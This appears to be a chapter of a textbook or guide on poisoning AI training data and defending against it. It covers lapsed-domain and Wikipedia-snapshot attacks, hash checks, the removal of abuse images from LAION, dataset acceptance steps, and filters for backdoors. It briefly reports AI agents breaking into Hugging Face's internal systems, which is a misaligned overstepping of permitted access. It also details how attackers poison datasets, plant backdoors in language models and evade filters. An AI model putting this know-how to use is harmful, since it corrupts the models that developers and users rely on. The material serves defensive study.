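Publishers release open datasets in two forms. One is a list of web addresses, each with a caption or other label, from which users download the data themselves. The German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images, as a list. Storing the images would take several hundred terabytes, and distributing copies of other people's pictures raises copyright and privacy problems. The other form is a snapshot, a copy of the data at one moment. Wikipedia and Common Crawl regularly publish new snapshots.

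The maker of a list controls the addresses and captions but not the content at those addresses, so a list is open to split-view poisoning. A snapshot doesn't change after publication, but it is open to frontrunning poisoning if an attacker can predict when the content will be copied.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how far each attack could go. They assumed an unskilled attacker with little money, no inside knowledge, and no way to add addresses to a list or change its captions. They poisoned no public data and ran their one training experiment on a private copy. Their later revision for a 2024 security conference uses domain prices from July 2023.

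### Buying lapsed domains

Domain names are leased, so if the owner of a hobby site stops paying, anyone can register the name and serve any file at the old image addresses. Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, once in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then calculated how many images an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on the domains with the most images per dollar. The last column of this table shows their percentages multiplied by the size of each dataset.

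| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Share for $1,000 (at least) | Images for $1,000 (roughly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M) | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
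| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |

Older lists have generally lost more of their domains, but the newer ones are so large that the same money buys far more images. Some attacks need a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples, so the last column is probably a better guide to the danger than the percentages. Even $60 a year would have given an attacker control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 41,000 or 75,000 images respectively.

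A new list is not safe either. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that the domains hosting 0.1% of it could already be bought for under $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting addresses, and some of the domains they collected first had lapsed before they published the list.

Controlling an address helps an attacker only if people still download from it. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, answered every image request with an error, and logged the requests. They counted a download only if one machine requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in a dataset, including some from all six domains, and if those images made up at least half of its requests. For CC3M, 64 of 2,401 machines met these criteria. Over six months, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker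 could have poisoned. The true number was probably higher, because the criteria miss anyone who splits a download across several machines.

Few people downloaded the largest lists in full. More people downloaded subsets, such as LAION-Aesthetics, whose images come almost entirely from LAION-2B-en. A developer who checks only a subset's name and age may not notice that it depends on old domains from the larger list.

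The measurements are three to four years old. Domains keep lapsing, so an old list that nobody has pruned is probably easier to poison in 2026 than it was then, unless the downloader checks the images. The maker of a list can remove part of the risk with little effort by deleting addresses on domains that no longer exist, since nobody can download images from them anyway. Checking the 5.6 million domains in LAION-400M takes about three hours at 500 lookups a second, the limit that Carlini and colleagues set themselves. The lookups won't reveal lapsed domains that somebody has already bought, because those resolve normally. To find them, the maker has to compare each domain's last registration date with the date of the list.

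### What 1,000 swapped images did

Attackers who buy a domain can change the pictures but not the captions, so they look for pictures whose captions already contain the text they need. Carlini and colleagues simulated this with CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with text and classifies a picture by finding the class name that fits it best. To make the model classify an unrelated photograph as an apple, they chose 1,000 images in LAION-400M that had "apple" in the caption and were on domains for sale, and replaced each one with that photograph.

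They did this for ten photographs, each with a different class name. They also took ten harmless pictures and used each to replace 1,000 images that the list marked as unsafe, so that the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion would block the harmless pictures. For each aim, the domains would have cost at most $1,000 in total.

The model gave the false class to 60% of the photographs in the first group. The filter blocked at least 90% of the pictures in the second group (the paper gives both "90%" and "above 90%"). The attack used 1,000 images per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset. These success rates are rough because they come from one training run with ten targets for each aim. Each target appeared 1,000 times, so the attack was easy to spot by looking for repeated pictures, and removing duplicates before training would have deleted nearly all of the poison.

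To check whether anyone had already carried out such an attack, Carlini and colleagues also looked for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. Among the CC3M domains with more than ten images, they found one, which belonged to a reseller who answered every image request with an advert. This has the same effect on a dataset as a crude poisoning attack, although the reseller's motive was to sell advertising.

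LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had kept the original images, so the researchers had only the features that CLIP had computed from them. By August 2022, 183 million images had changed at least slightly, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains had at least one changed image. The researchers examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none looked malicious. This makes a large attack before that date unlikely, but someone who bought an obscure domain hosting a few hundred images could have escaped notice.

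### Edits timed for a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia does not allow crawlers to copy its live site, so developers train on its snapshots. When Carlini and colleagues studied these snapshots, English Wikipedia made one on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each took nearly a day to make. Articles were copied in a fixed order at a steady pace, and a public page showed the progress. The researchers could use the timing of one snapshot to predict when the next would reach a given article, usually to within about an hour.

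An attacker also needs the edit to last until the article is copied. The researchers found in 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history that about 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. They estimated that if an attacker timed one edit to each article as well as possible, at least 6.5% of the edits would still be there when the articles were copied into the snapshot. This estimate is much lower than 32% because it counts only edits that would survive under the least favourable assumption about the exact time of copying.

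This figure is a low estimate of the chance that one well-timed edit succeeds, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners make it sound like a ceiling in their 2025 guidance, which says "as much as 6.5%" of Wikipedia. The share of the whole encyclopedia that an attacker could poison is far smaller, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals. For a single article, the chance may be higher than 6.5%, because the attacker can restore the edit after someone removes it.

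Across 35 other languages, the same method gave estimates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Twenty-two of the 35 were easier targets than English. Their snapshots are shorter and vary less from one to the next, so their timing is easier to predict. Developers also tend to rely more on Wikipedia in these languages because less other text is available.

Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, for ethical reasons. They identified reversals by searching editors' comments for typical words, which misses some. Their reversal times also leave out vandalism that nobody noticed, which gets into the snapshot without having to be timed.

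### Random order or a day's delay

Wikipedia could make the timing unpredictable by copying articles in random order. The average reversal took 2.5 hours. If the snapshot took 24 hours, it would catch an edit that lasted for 2.5 hours with a probability of

$$\frac{2.5}{24} \approx 10\%,$$

so about 90% of such edits would miss it. Half of all reversals came within five minutes, and an edit that lasts five minutes would have a chance of only 0.3%.

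Random order helps because an attacker can no longer aim at the last few minutes and has to keep the edit in place all day. Its figure of 10% can't be compared directly with the 6.5%, so the higher number doesn't show that random order makes things worse. The 10% uses the average reversal time, which a few slow reversals raise, while the 6.5% assumes the worst for the attacker at every step.

The other defence is to delay publication. Wikipedia could copy the articles, hold the copy for a day, and apply any reversals that trusted editors make in that time before publishing it. Of the bad edits that editors eventually revert, they catch 50% within five minutes and 90% within a day, according to the edit history. A day's delay would therefore cut the share of these edits that gets through from 50% to 10%. Wikipedia should apply only trusted editors' changes, because an attacker could otherwise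 use the delay to delete accurate text.

Both defences are weaker for articles that few people watch and for languages with few volunteers. They also do nothing about an edit that looks correct to a human reader.

Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem before the paper came out, but the acknowledgement did not commit it to changing the procedure. A developer should therefore find out how the current snapshots work before relying on either defence. Developers can also create the delay themselves, because Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit. They can take a snapshot, wait a few days, and drop the last-minute changes that experienced editors have since reverted.

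A general crawl such as Common Crawl has no team of editors to wait for. The 2025 guidance suggests relying on agreement between websites instead, for example by accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites. This would stop someone who owns one lapsed domain, but not the Pravda network, which can put the same article on hundreds of sites. Agreement is only useful evidence if the sites are independent. The guidance advises organisations that can't do this work to avoid web-crawled datasets until better safeguards exist.

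### The price of strict hashes

Checking cryptographic hashes completely prevents split-view poisoning. When the maker of a list of image addresses collects an image $x$, they also publish its hash $H(x)$. Anyone who later downloads a file $x'$ from the same address computes $H(x')$ and discards the file unless the two hashes match.

The maintainers of CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B began to publish hashes of their images after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the download program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. But three large datasets released after the first version of their paper still had no hashes.

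Published hashes help only if someone checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two old collections of faces, both came with hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one could verify them. The developer also has to know what a hash covers. One version of LAION-5B came with hashes of each image's address and caption, which would match even if somebody had replaced the image itself.

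Reviewers at the 2024 conference objected that the attack works only where ordinary integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no flaw in established security. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacks these checks, and that dataset makers have a reason to leave them out, because applying them means losing a lot of data.

CC3M shows how expensive. In 2023 the researchers downloaded it again and compared the files with the originals from 2018.

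| CC3M images | Number | Share of the original list |
|---|---|---|
| On the original list | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
| Online with a matching hash | 1.1 million | 33% |
| Online but changed | 1.8 million | 55% |

A strict hash check would discard 62% of the CC3M images that still exist. Most of those probably changed for innocent reasons, as when a site resizes its pictures or saves them in a new format. An attacker could have bought about 2,600 CC3M images for $1,000. The check would reject all of those, but also nearly 700 changed images for each one. LAION-400M's makers decided to make the hashes optional because, in the researchers' words, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

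As a compromise, a developer could keep a changed image if its domain has had the same owner since the list was published. Carlini and colleagues used this test to look for past attacks. It would exclude images from anyone who has since bought a lapsed domain, but not images swapped by the existing owner or by an intruder on the website. Looking up the ownership of millions of domains is also slow, although a developer can start with those that host the most changed images.

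The easiest way to avoid the loss is to download early. The files listed in CC3M had had five years to change. A developer who downloads the files soon after a list is released, checks their hashes and keeps them can use them for years without further loss.

### Why looser fingerprints do not stop an attacker

A perceptual hash summarises what an image looks like. It changes little or not at all when someone resizes or recompresses the file, so it would let a developer keep many of the 1.8 million changed images in CC3M. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. They are useful for catching accidental replacements, such as the reseller's advert, which looks nothing like the picture it replaced.

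An attacker can get around perceptual hashes because many different files share the same hash, and only one of them needs to be harmful. The clean-label attack that placed a dog beside a fish in a network's features needed only small changes to the dog's pixels, and perceptual hashes are designed to ignore small changes. Carlini and colleagues recommend SHA-256, a cryptographic hash for which nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches.

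### Abuse images with matching hashes

A matching hash proves that a file hasn't changed since somebody hashed it, but the original may already have been tainted. For example, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that LAION-5B, a list of links to images, included links to images of child sexual abuse. There were 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. LAION took down LAION-5B and LAION-400M in December 2023.

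The crawl collected these images by accident, not through an attack on models. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that they came from a wide range of sites, including mainstream social media. LAION's filters missed them. By the time Thiel reported them, LAION had computed hashes for the images in response to the work on split-view poisoning. An abuse image that had not changed since it was hashed would have passed the strictest hash check.

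LAION later used the same hashes to clean the list. Two child-protection organisations supplied 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and links, and Thiel supplied others. LAION compared them with its own hashes, so its staff did not have to open any suspect images. In August 2024 it released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, without the 2,236 links that matched.

LAION (2024) calls 2,236 an upper limit on the number of links to known abuse material, since many of the links no longer worked. But the comparison covered only material that its partners knew of by July 2024 and could find only exact copies. LAION found only 1,714 links matching the 3,114 hashes that Thiel provided, so many of the hashes had no match. The cleaned list therefore excludes the known files that LAION could match, but it may still link to other abuse images.

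A looser fingerprint works better for finding forbidden images. Stanford's researchers relied mainly on tools such as PhotoDNA, which can recognise a known image after someone has resized or lightly edited it. A mistaken match in such a search removes one harmless picture, but if a developer uses the same kind of fingerprint to decide which changed files to accept, a mistaken match lets in poisoned data.

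LAION also removed about 65 million entries, only about 1% of the list, that an automatic classifier had rated as very likely to be unsafe and that contained suspicious keywords. These extra removals keep the illegal links hidden among millions of harmless ones when the old and new versions are compared. People with old copies can delete everything that is missing from the new version, but they have to do this themselves. Stanford Internet Observatory points out that an open dataset is hard to clean, and its spread hard to stop, when no central authority hosts the data.

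Hashes also cannot reveal changes made before they were computed. LAION computed its hashes in early 2023, but LAION-400M dates from 2021 and nobody had kept its original files. If somebody had bought a domain and swapped its images between those dates, the poisoned images would now have valid hashes, although the search for changed domains makes this unlikely on a large scale.

### Code in uploads and intruders at the host

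A dataset can also harm the computer that opens it. Some datasets come with a loading script, a program that unpacks the data on the developer's machine and can do anything else the developer's account allows. A script that steals passwords is ordinary malware, but it leads to data poisoning if the thief uses the passwords to change training data.

In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found such a script in a fake copy of an OpenAI model on Hugging Face. The attackers had copied the real model's description word for word. Within about 18 hours their version had reached the top of the site's trending list, with roughly 244,000 downloads. A fake dataset could just as easily fool a developer who judges datasets by their download counts.

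Intruders have also broken into the host itself. Dataconomy (2024) reported that Hugging Face had detected unauthorised access to secrets stored in Spaces, its service for sharing AI apps, and had revoked the affected access tokens, which programs use in place of passwords. The report concerned apps, but a stolen token with permission to edit a dataset would let a thief publish a new version under the original maker's name.

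In July 2026, AI agents used a malicious dataset to break into some of Hugging Face's internal systems, and OpenAI later found that the agents were probably its own. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets but no evidence of tampering with public ones.

The company made that finding itself and published it while still assessing the damage. A developer who had recorded a public dataset's hash before the break-in could check for changes without relying on the host, by downloading the same version again and comparing the hashes.

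### Steps for accepting a dataset

The 2025 guidance asks developers to check a dataset before it enters their systems, sign it on acceptance and protect it from then on. Larkspur does none of this for its conversation dataset. An engineer could replace the firm's download script with these steps:

1. Check the publisher and the history. Follow a link from the maker's own website or paper, since the host's search results may show a copy under a similar name. See how old the account is, who can approve changes, and whether the dataset has recently passed to a new maintainer.
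2. Pin one version. Hosts usually give every version its own identifier, so the engineer can request that version and not "the latest".
3. Download into quarantine, meaning storage that no training script can read, on a machine with no passwords or access tokens for the firm's other systems.
4. Verify the hashes against values from somewhere other than the download page. An intruder who can replace a file on the host can usually replace the hash printed beside it.
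5. Load the files without running any code that came with them. Plain text and tables don't need a loading script. If a dataset can't do without one, run it once on an isolated machine and keep only the output.
6. Compare the data with an independent copy, such as an earlier download or one from a university that saved it years ago. A mirror that copies the host every night is not independent, because it copies any tampering too.
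7. Keep the dataset in quarantine while someone screens its contents for poison, and for a further week or two in case other users report a problem.
8. Sign the accepted copy, record where it came from, and train only on that copy.

If the dataset is a list of web addresses, the engineer would also decide beforehand what to do with images that have changed, then check each image against its hash during the download.

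The steps stop different attacks. Pinning a version protects Larkspur from a maker who turns malicious after gaining users, but it also keeps out later corrections, including the removal of poison, so someone at Larkspur has to read the maker's announcements. Quarantine helps only if somebody finds the problem before it ends. Thiel's report on LAION-5B appeared more than a year after the dataset's release in 2022, so a two-week quarantine would not have helped.

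Comparing a new version of a dataset with the last accepted one saves the most reading. Suppose Larkspur accepted a version with 50,000 conversations, and the new one has 52,000. A program that hashes each conversation finds that 49,700 are unchanged, 300 have changed and 2,000 are new. If an attacker has slipped in 50 poisoned conversations since the accepted version, they are all among those 2,300.

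| 200 conversations chosen at random from | Chance of including at least one poisoned one |
|---|---|
| The whole new version (52,000) | 18% |
| The changed and new conversations (2,300) | 99% |

A person could read all 2,300 in about a week, at one minute each. The comparison cannot detect poison that was already in the first version, so Larkspur should examine that version most carefully.

### Signatures and provenance records

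A hash shows that a file has changed but not who changed it. A digital signature lets a developer check that the file came from the dataset's maker. The maker uses a secret key to turn the file's hash into a signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check. Nobody can produce a valid signature for a different file without the secret key. If an intruder at the host replaces both the file and its hash, the new file will still fail the check, as long as the maker keeps the secret key somewhere else. The signature does not help if the maker is the attacker, or if the developer got the public key from a page the intruder controls.

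The 2025 guidance recommends that the maker sign the original data and that anyone who later revises it sign the revision. It also recommends signature methods that could withstand a future quantum computer, which matters more for data an organisation will keep for decades than for Larkspur's filter.

Larkspur would sign the dataset again with its own key when it accepts it. The firm's provenance record would list the address and version, the date, the hash, the person who approved it and every later change, such as the removal of duplicates. The guidance wants such records to be append-only, meaning that people can add entries but not alter old ones. One common way to do this is to give each entry a hash that depends on the entry before it:

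$$h_k = H(e_k, h_{k-1}),$$

where $e_k$ is the text of entry $k$. If somebody changes entry 5, its hash no longer matches, and correcting that hash breaks the one for entry 6, and so on to the end. An intruder with control of the whole record could recalculate them all, so Larkspur should keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere that its data engineers can't edit.

The check has to happen before every training run, because an employee could alter the data a month after it passed every other step. If the check fails, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise the developer to abort the run and audit the whole database. For a small firm, the main expenses are staff time and storage for old versions, which accumulate because the agencies also advise developers to save a permanently altered item as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one.

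An append-only record conflicts with the duty to delete some data. If Larkspur learned that a dataset contained illegal images or a customer's private mail, it would have to delete the files, but it could keep each file's hash, the date and the reason in the record. The hashes would let the firm recognise the same files if they arrived in another dataset.

The guidance also suggests asking dataset makers for a formal certificate that their data contains nothing known to be compromised. LAION could have signed one in good faith in 2022, because it had run its filters and did not yet know about the abuse images. A more useful certificate would state which checks the maker ran, when, and against which lists, so the developer can see what is left to check.

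## Screening data before training

A dataset can come from the right publisher, match every hash and still contain poison that was there from the start. When Larkspur quarantines its 50,000 conversations, an engineer still has to look for bad examples among them. Nobody will read them all, so the engineer needs a program to pick out the ones to read or delete. Every such filter relies on a particular difference between poison and clean data, and it misses poison that lacks that difference.

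### Outlier removal

The simplest assumption is that poisoned examples look unusual. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes five common filters based on this assumption. Each turns an example into a list of numbers, such as word counts, scores how unusual the example is, and removes the highest-scoring share of each class.

| What the filter measures | What it assumes | Where the assumption fails |
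|---|---|---|
| Distance from the class average | Clean examples of a class resemble each other | The class contains several kinds of clean example |
| The same distance, but only along the line between the two class averages | Poison stands out in the features that separate the classes | The poison is odd in some other way |
| Loss under a model trained on all the data | The model fits clean examples better than poisoned ones | The poison is easy to learn |
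| The part of an example that the main patterns in the data don't explain | Clean data follow a few main patterns | The clean data are very varied |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest example | Poisoned examples are isolated | The poisoned examples resemble each other |

The first filter would probably have caught the emails containing a whole dictionary that were used to poison SpamBayes, because ordinary messages have far fewer words. The last would have done badly against the 1,000 copies of one photograph in the simulated attack on LAION-400M, since each copy has 999 identical neighbours, but a search for duplicates finds such copies easily.

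*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested the loss filter on a Llama model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, 1% of which were poisoned to make it refuse certain requests. Deleting the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as deleting half at random would. About 52 poisoned examples remained among 5,000, so the poison rate hardly changed. Refusals are short and predictable, and the model learned them more easily than full answers.

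Koh and colleagues found that outlier filters defeated every existing attack they tried, but new attacks they designed to evade the filters raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% with only 3% poisoned data. A clean result is therefore good evidence against careless attackers but weak evidence against careful ones. Suppose 2% of datasets like Larkspur's are poisoned, half by careless attackers, whom the filter catches 95% of the time, and half by careful ones, whom it catches 5% of the time. If the filter finds nothing, the chance that the dataset is poisoned drops only to about 1%, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from careful attackers.

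### Spectral signatures

A backdoor that is nearly invisible in the data can be obvious inside a model that has learned it. A small mark in the corner of a picture changes a few pixels, but a network that uses the mark to choose a label has to give it a lot of weight in its features, the internal values from which it decides. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a filter:

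1. Train a network on the suspect data, including any poison.
2. Take all the examples with one label, and record the feature vector $R(x_i)$ that the network computes for each.
3. Centre the vectors by subtracting their average, $\hat{R}$.
4. Find the direction $v$ in which the centred vectors vary most.
5. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction, $\tau_i = \left((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\right)^2$.
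6. Remove the examples with the highest scores. Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples they think the class could contain.
7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on what is left.

The method works if the direction of greatest variation leads from the clean examples to the poisoned ones. Suppose both groups have a variance of $\sigma^2$ in every direction, their averages are a distance $\Delta$ apart, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned. The variance along the line between the two averages is then

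$$\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1 - \varepsilon)\Delta^2.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $\Delta = 12$ and 5% of examples poisoned, the variance is 7.8 along the poisoned direction and 1 along every other, so the method easily picks the right direction. A typical poisoned example lies 11.4 from the overall average and scores about 130, while a typical clean one scores around 1.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 marked, mislabelled images to one class of 5,000. In most runs, the filter removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images. In its worst run, it missed 57 of 250. Even so, the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining, while a network trained on clean data made the same error 1.2% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92% to 93%.

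The filter deletes many more clean images than poisoned ones. If the developer allows for 250 poisoned images per class, the filter removes 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total. At most 250 of those are poisoned, so at least 3,500 are clean, about 7% of the dataset. CIFAR-10 has enough images to tolerate that loss, but a class with only 100 rare examples might not.

### Activation clustering

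In 2018, Bryant Chen and others at IBM described a related filter called activation clustering. It also starts from a network trained on the suspect data. For each label, it compresses the feature vectors to a few dimensions and splits them into two groups. In a clean class, the groups should be close together and fairly even in size. In a poisoned class, the marked images should form a small, separate group, because the network relies on different features to give them the same label.

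Unlike the spectral method, this one doesn't require a guess at the amount of poison, but somebody has to decide when a small group is suspicious. A clean class can also split into groups naturally. Larkspur's phishing messages might divide into a large group of fake delivery notices and a small one of fake tax refunds, and deleting the small group would help an attacker by removing those examples from the training data.

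Tran and colleagues tested the spectral method on a mixed class by merging cats and dogs into one class called "pets". The method still removed every poisoned car labelled as a pet. But the cars were quite unlike both cats and dogs, so the test gives little evidence about how well the method detects poison that resembles one part of a varied class.

### Faint traces

Both methods get weaker as poison gets rarer. If only 0.1% of the class in the earlier example were poisoned, the variance along the telling direction would be 1.14, and almost any natural difference among the clean examples would hide it. Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the two groups when

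$$\Delta^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The method is guaranteed to work only if the averages are about 11 times $\sigma$ apart at 5% poison, or about 77 times at 0.1%. It may still work at smaller distances. Backdoors can work at low poisoning rates. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack on models that process computer code succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of examples poisoned.

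The method also fails if the network places poisoned and clean examples close together. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on poisoned images that had neither a visible trigger nor a wrong label. Each test class had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the filter selected 135. A random 135 would have included about 17 poisoned images on average. The filter caught none for most pairs of classes, even though the researchers had specified which class to search. In the best pair, it caught almost half of the poisoned images.

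Features from a separate, trustworthy model are no substitute here, because a network that never learned the backdoor has not been trained to give the trigger any weight. Such features helped with label errors because the task there was to check whether an image looks like its label. Tran and colleagues could not detect the marks they had added from the raw pixels.

Pretraining text has no labels, so examples can't be compared within a labeled class. If a developer treated a whole corpus as one class, its greatest variation would probably be between languages or topics, not between clean and poisoned text. Captions give screening methods more information to use. *TraceGuard* (2026) ranks image-caption pairs in several ways, looks for patterns that many suspicious pairs share, and decides how much to remove without an estimate of the poison rate. It suppressed diverse attacks across 19 configurations.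 Its stated limits include adaptive attacks and false positives on clean data, so a developer would lose some data even if none of it was poisoned.

### Fifty models and a vote

The certified defence against label flips trains many models on separate slices of the data and then takes a vote among them, without trying to find the poison. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) also certified a version against examples that an attacker adds or deletes. One added example, like one flipped label, affects only one model.

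Suppose 50 models classify a photograph. Thirty-eight say "stop sign", nine say "speed limit" and three say something else. Each poisoned example can at worst move one vote from the first class to the second, which reduces the lead of 29 by two. The prediction is safe against

$$\left\lfloor \frac{38 - 9}{2} \right\rfloor = 14$$

poisoned examples. After 14 changed votes, the result is 24 to 23 and the answer is still "stop sign". A fifteenth could reverse it. If the attacker edits existing examples, each edit counts as a deletion and an addition, because the edited example may end up in a different slice, so the same vote is safe against seven edits.

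The guarantee doesn't depend on what the poison looks like or how clever the attacker is. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger has no effect on models trained without poison.

As with label flips, the guarantee lowers accuracy. The last column of this table gives the number of added or deleted examples at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and provably safe.

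| Dataset | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Poisoned examples tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Tran and colleagues' single network, which had a different design, scored 92.7% on CIFAR-10. Digits are easy enough that a model can learn something from 20 of them, so splitting the data into more slices and training more models strengthens the guarantee. With photographs, more slices weaken both the guarantee and the accuracy, because poorly trained models disagree and the winning label's lead in the vote shrinks.

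A better voting scheme may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least $n$ clean examples to learn, no method can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $N$. If the conjecture holds, partition voting with the most data-efficient models is already within a constant factor of that limit, and better guarantees have to come from models that learn from fewer examples.

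Large language models need enormous amounts of text, which is one likely reason the method has not carried over to them. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 501 models that all agree. Dividing the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model among these models would give each about 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for the single model, and a model that small would not be useful as an assistant.

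Voting also works only if different models can give the same answer, and two good summaries of an email may not share a sentence. The models could vote on each next token, but each token would then need its own margin, and the smallest margin would set the guarantee for the whole reply. All 501 models would have to run for every token.

A developer could fine-tune 50 copies of one pretrained model on separate slices of the fine-tuning data. This might suit a narrow task such as sorting messages, because the copies could already process the language. It would not protect against poison in the pretraining data, which all 50 copies would share.

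### Quality filters for web text and code

Developers mostly screen pretraining data with filters that judge whether a document is well-formed and useful. These filters sometimes catch poison by accident. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), researchers created texts to plant a hidden behaviour during pretraining, and a public quality classifier rated every one as low quality. The researchers had not tried to make the texts look natural, and they expect that further work could do so.

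Poison written in fluent prose or tidy code is harder to catch. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, the protest project that feeds faulty code and text to crawlers. Three of the researchers read 322 of the responses and found a false claim, a misused or invented programming function, or broken logic in 68%. The team then ran the collection through four public pipelines, three for text and one for code, that developers have used to build open training sets.

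| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM | StarCoder2 (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% | – |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% | – |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% | – |
| Poison Fountain code | – | – | – | 93.6% |
| Unfiltered code from GitHub | – | – | – | 95.0% |

The figures are the shares that passed the filters. The code filter barely distinguished faulty programs from genuine ones, and faulty programs made up 67% of the audited sample before filtering and 65% after. The text filters removed much of Poison Fountain's output, but mostly because of its format. The rule that removed most of it removed an even larger share of genuine documentation.

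Some of the learned filters passed the faulty text more often than genuine pages. DCLM's classifier, tested on its own, scored 43% of Poison Fountain's text above its threshold, compared with 11% of genuine English pages from the crawl. Such classifiers give high scores to pages that resemble instructive writing, and most of the faulty text looked like software manuals.

The researchers also filtered three sets of poison from published attacks, along with clean versions of the same documents. The share that passed differed by at most 6.4 percentage points between the poisoned and clean versions. Those attacks had already worked on models, whereas nobody has measured how Poison Fountain's output affects one.

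Zhang and colleagues recommend checking facts, programming functions and program behaviour directly. Checking only for missing software libraries would probably do little, because in their data 3% of the poisoned code referred to a library that the check could not find, compared with 10% in The Stack, a standard collection of real code. Running the programs against tests would be more informative, but most code on the web comes without tests.

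The study covers public pipelines, and a large company's private filters may do better. But some protest material does get through. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two monthly crawls and found one page from Nepenthes, the crawler trap.

### Review by another model

A language model can judge an example by its meaning, which a formatting rule can't, but it is slow and often wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same checklist as three human readers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the readers' agreement with each other was 0.92, while the models' agreement with the readers' verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57.

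*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a model judge and three anomaly detectors on a dataset of mathematics problems, with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 benign ones. The judge checked whether each question-and-answer pair suited the task and was safe, and whether the answer addressed the question. Most configurations found no poisoned examples. The best, an anomaly detector, reached an F1 score of 0.378, about what a detector would score by finding 38 of the 100 poisoned examples and raising 62 false alarms. The poisoned pairs were ordinary, relevant text with nothing harmful in them, so a judge that looked at one pair at a time had little basis for flagging them.

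Model review is also limited by the computation it requires. Reading a document takes a model about a third of the computation needed to train on it, so having a model of the same size review the whole pretraining corpus would add roughly a third to the computation used for training. A small classifier would need far less, but would probably be less accurate.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

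Influence methods start from something the model does and look for the training examples responsible. Retraining the model once without each example would give a direct answer, but would take as many training runs as there are examples. An influence function estimates the effect from a single trained model, as *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains. If $f$ measures the behaviour, for example the probability of a certain reply, then giving example $x_i$ slightly more weight in training changes $f$ in proportion to

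$$-\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(x_i, \theta).$$

The last factor measures how the example pushes on the parameters, $H^{-1}$ corrects for how freely the parameters can move in each direction, and the first factor measures how much that movement changes the behaviour. *IF-GUIDE* uses the scores to find examples that make a model write toxic text, then trains the model away from them.

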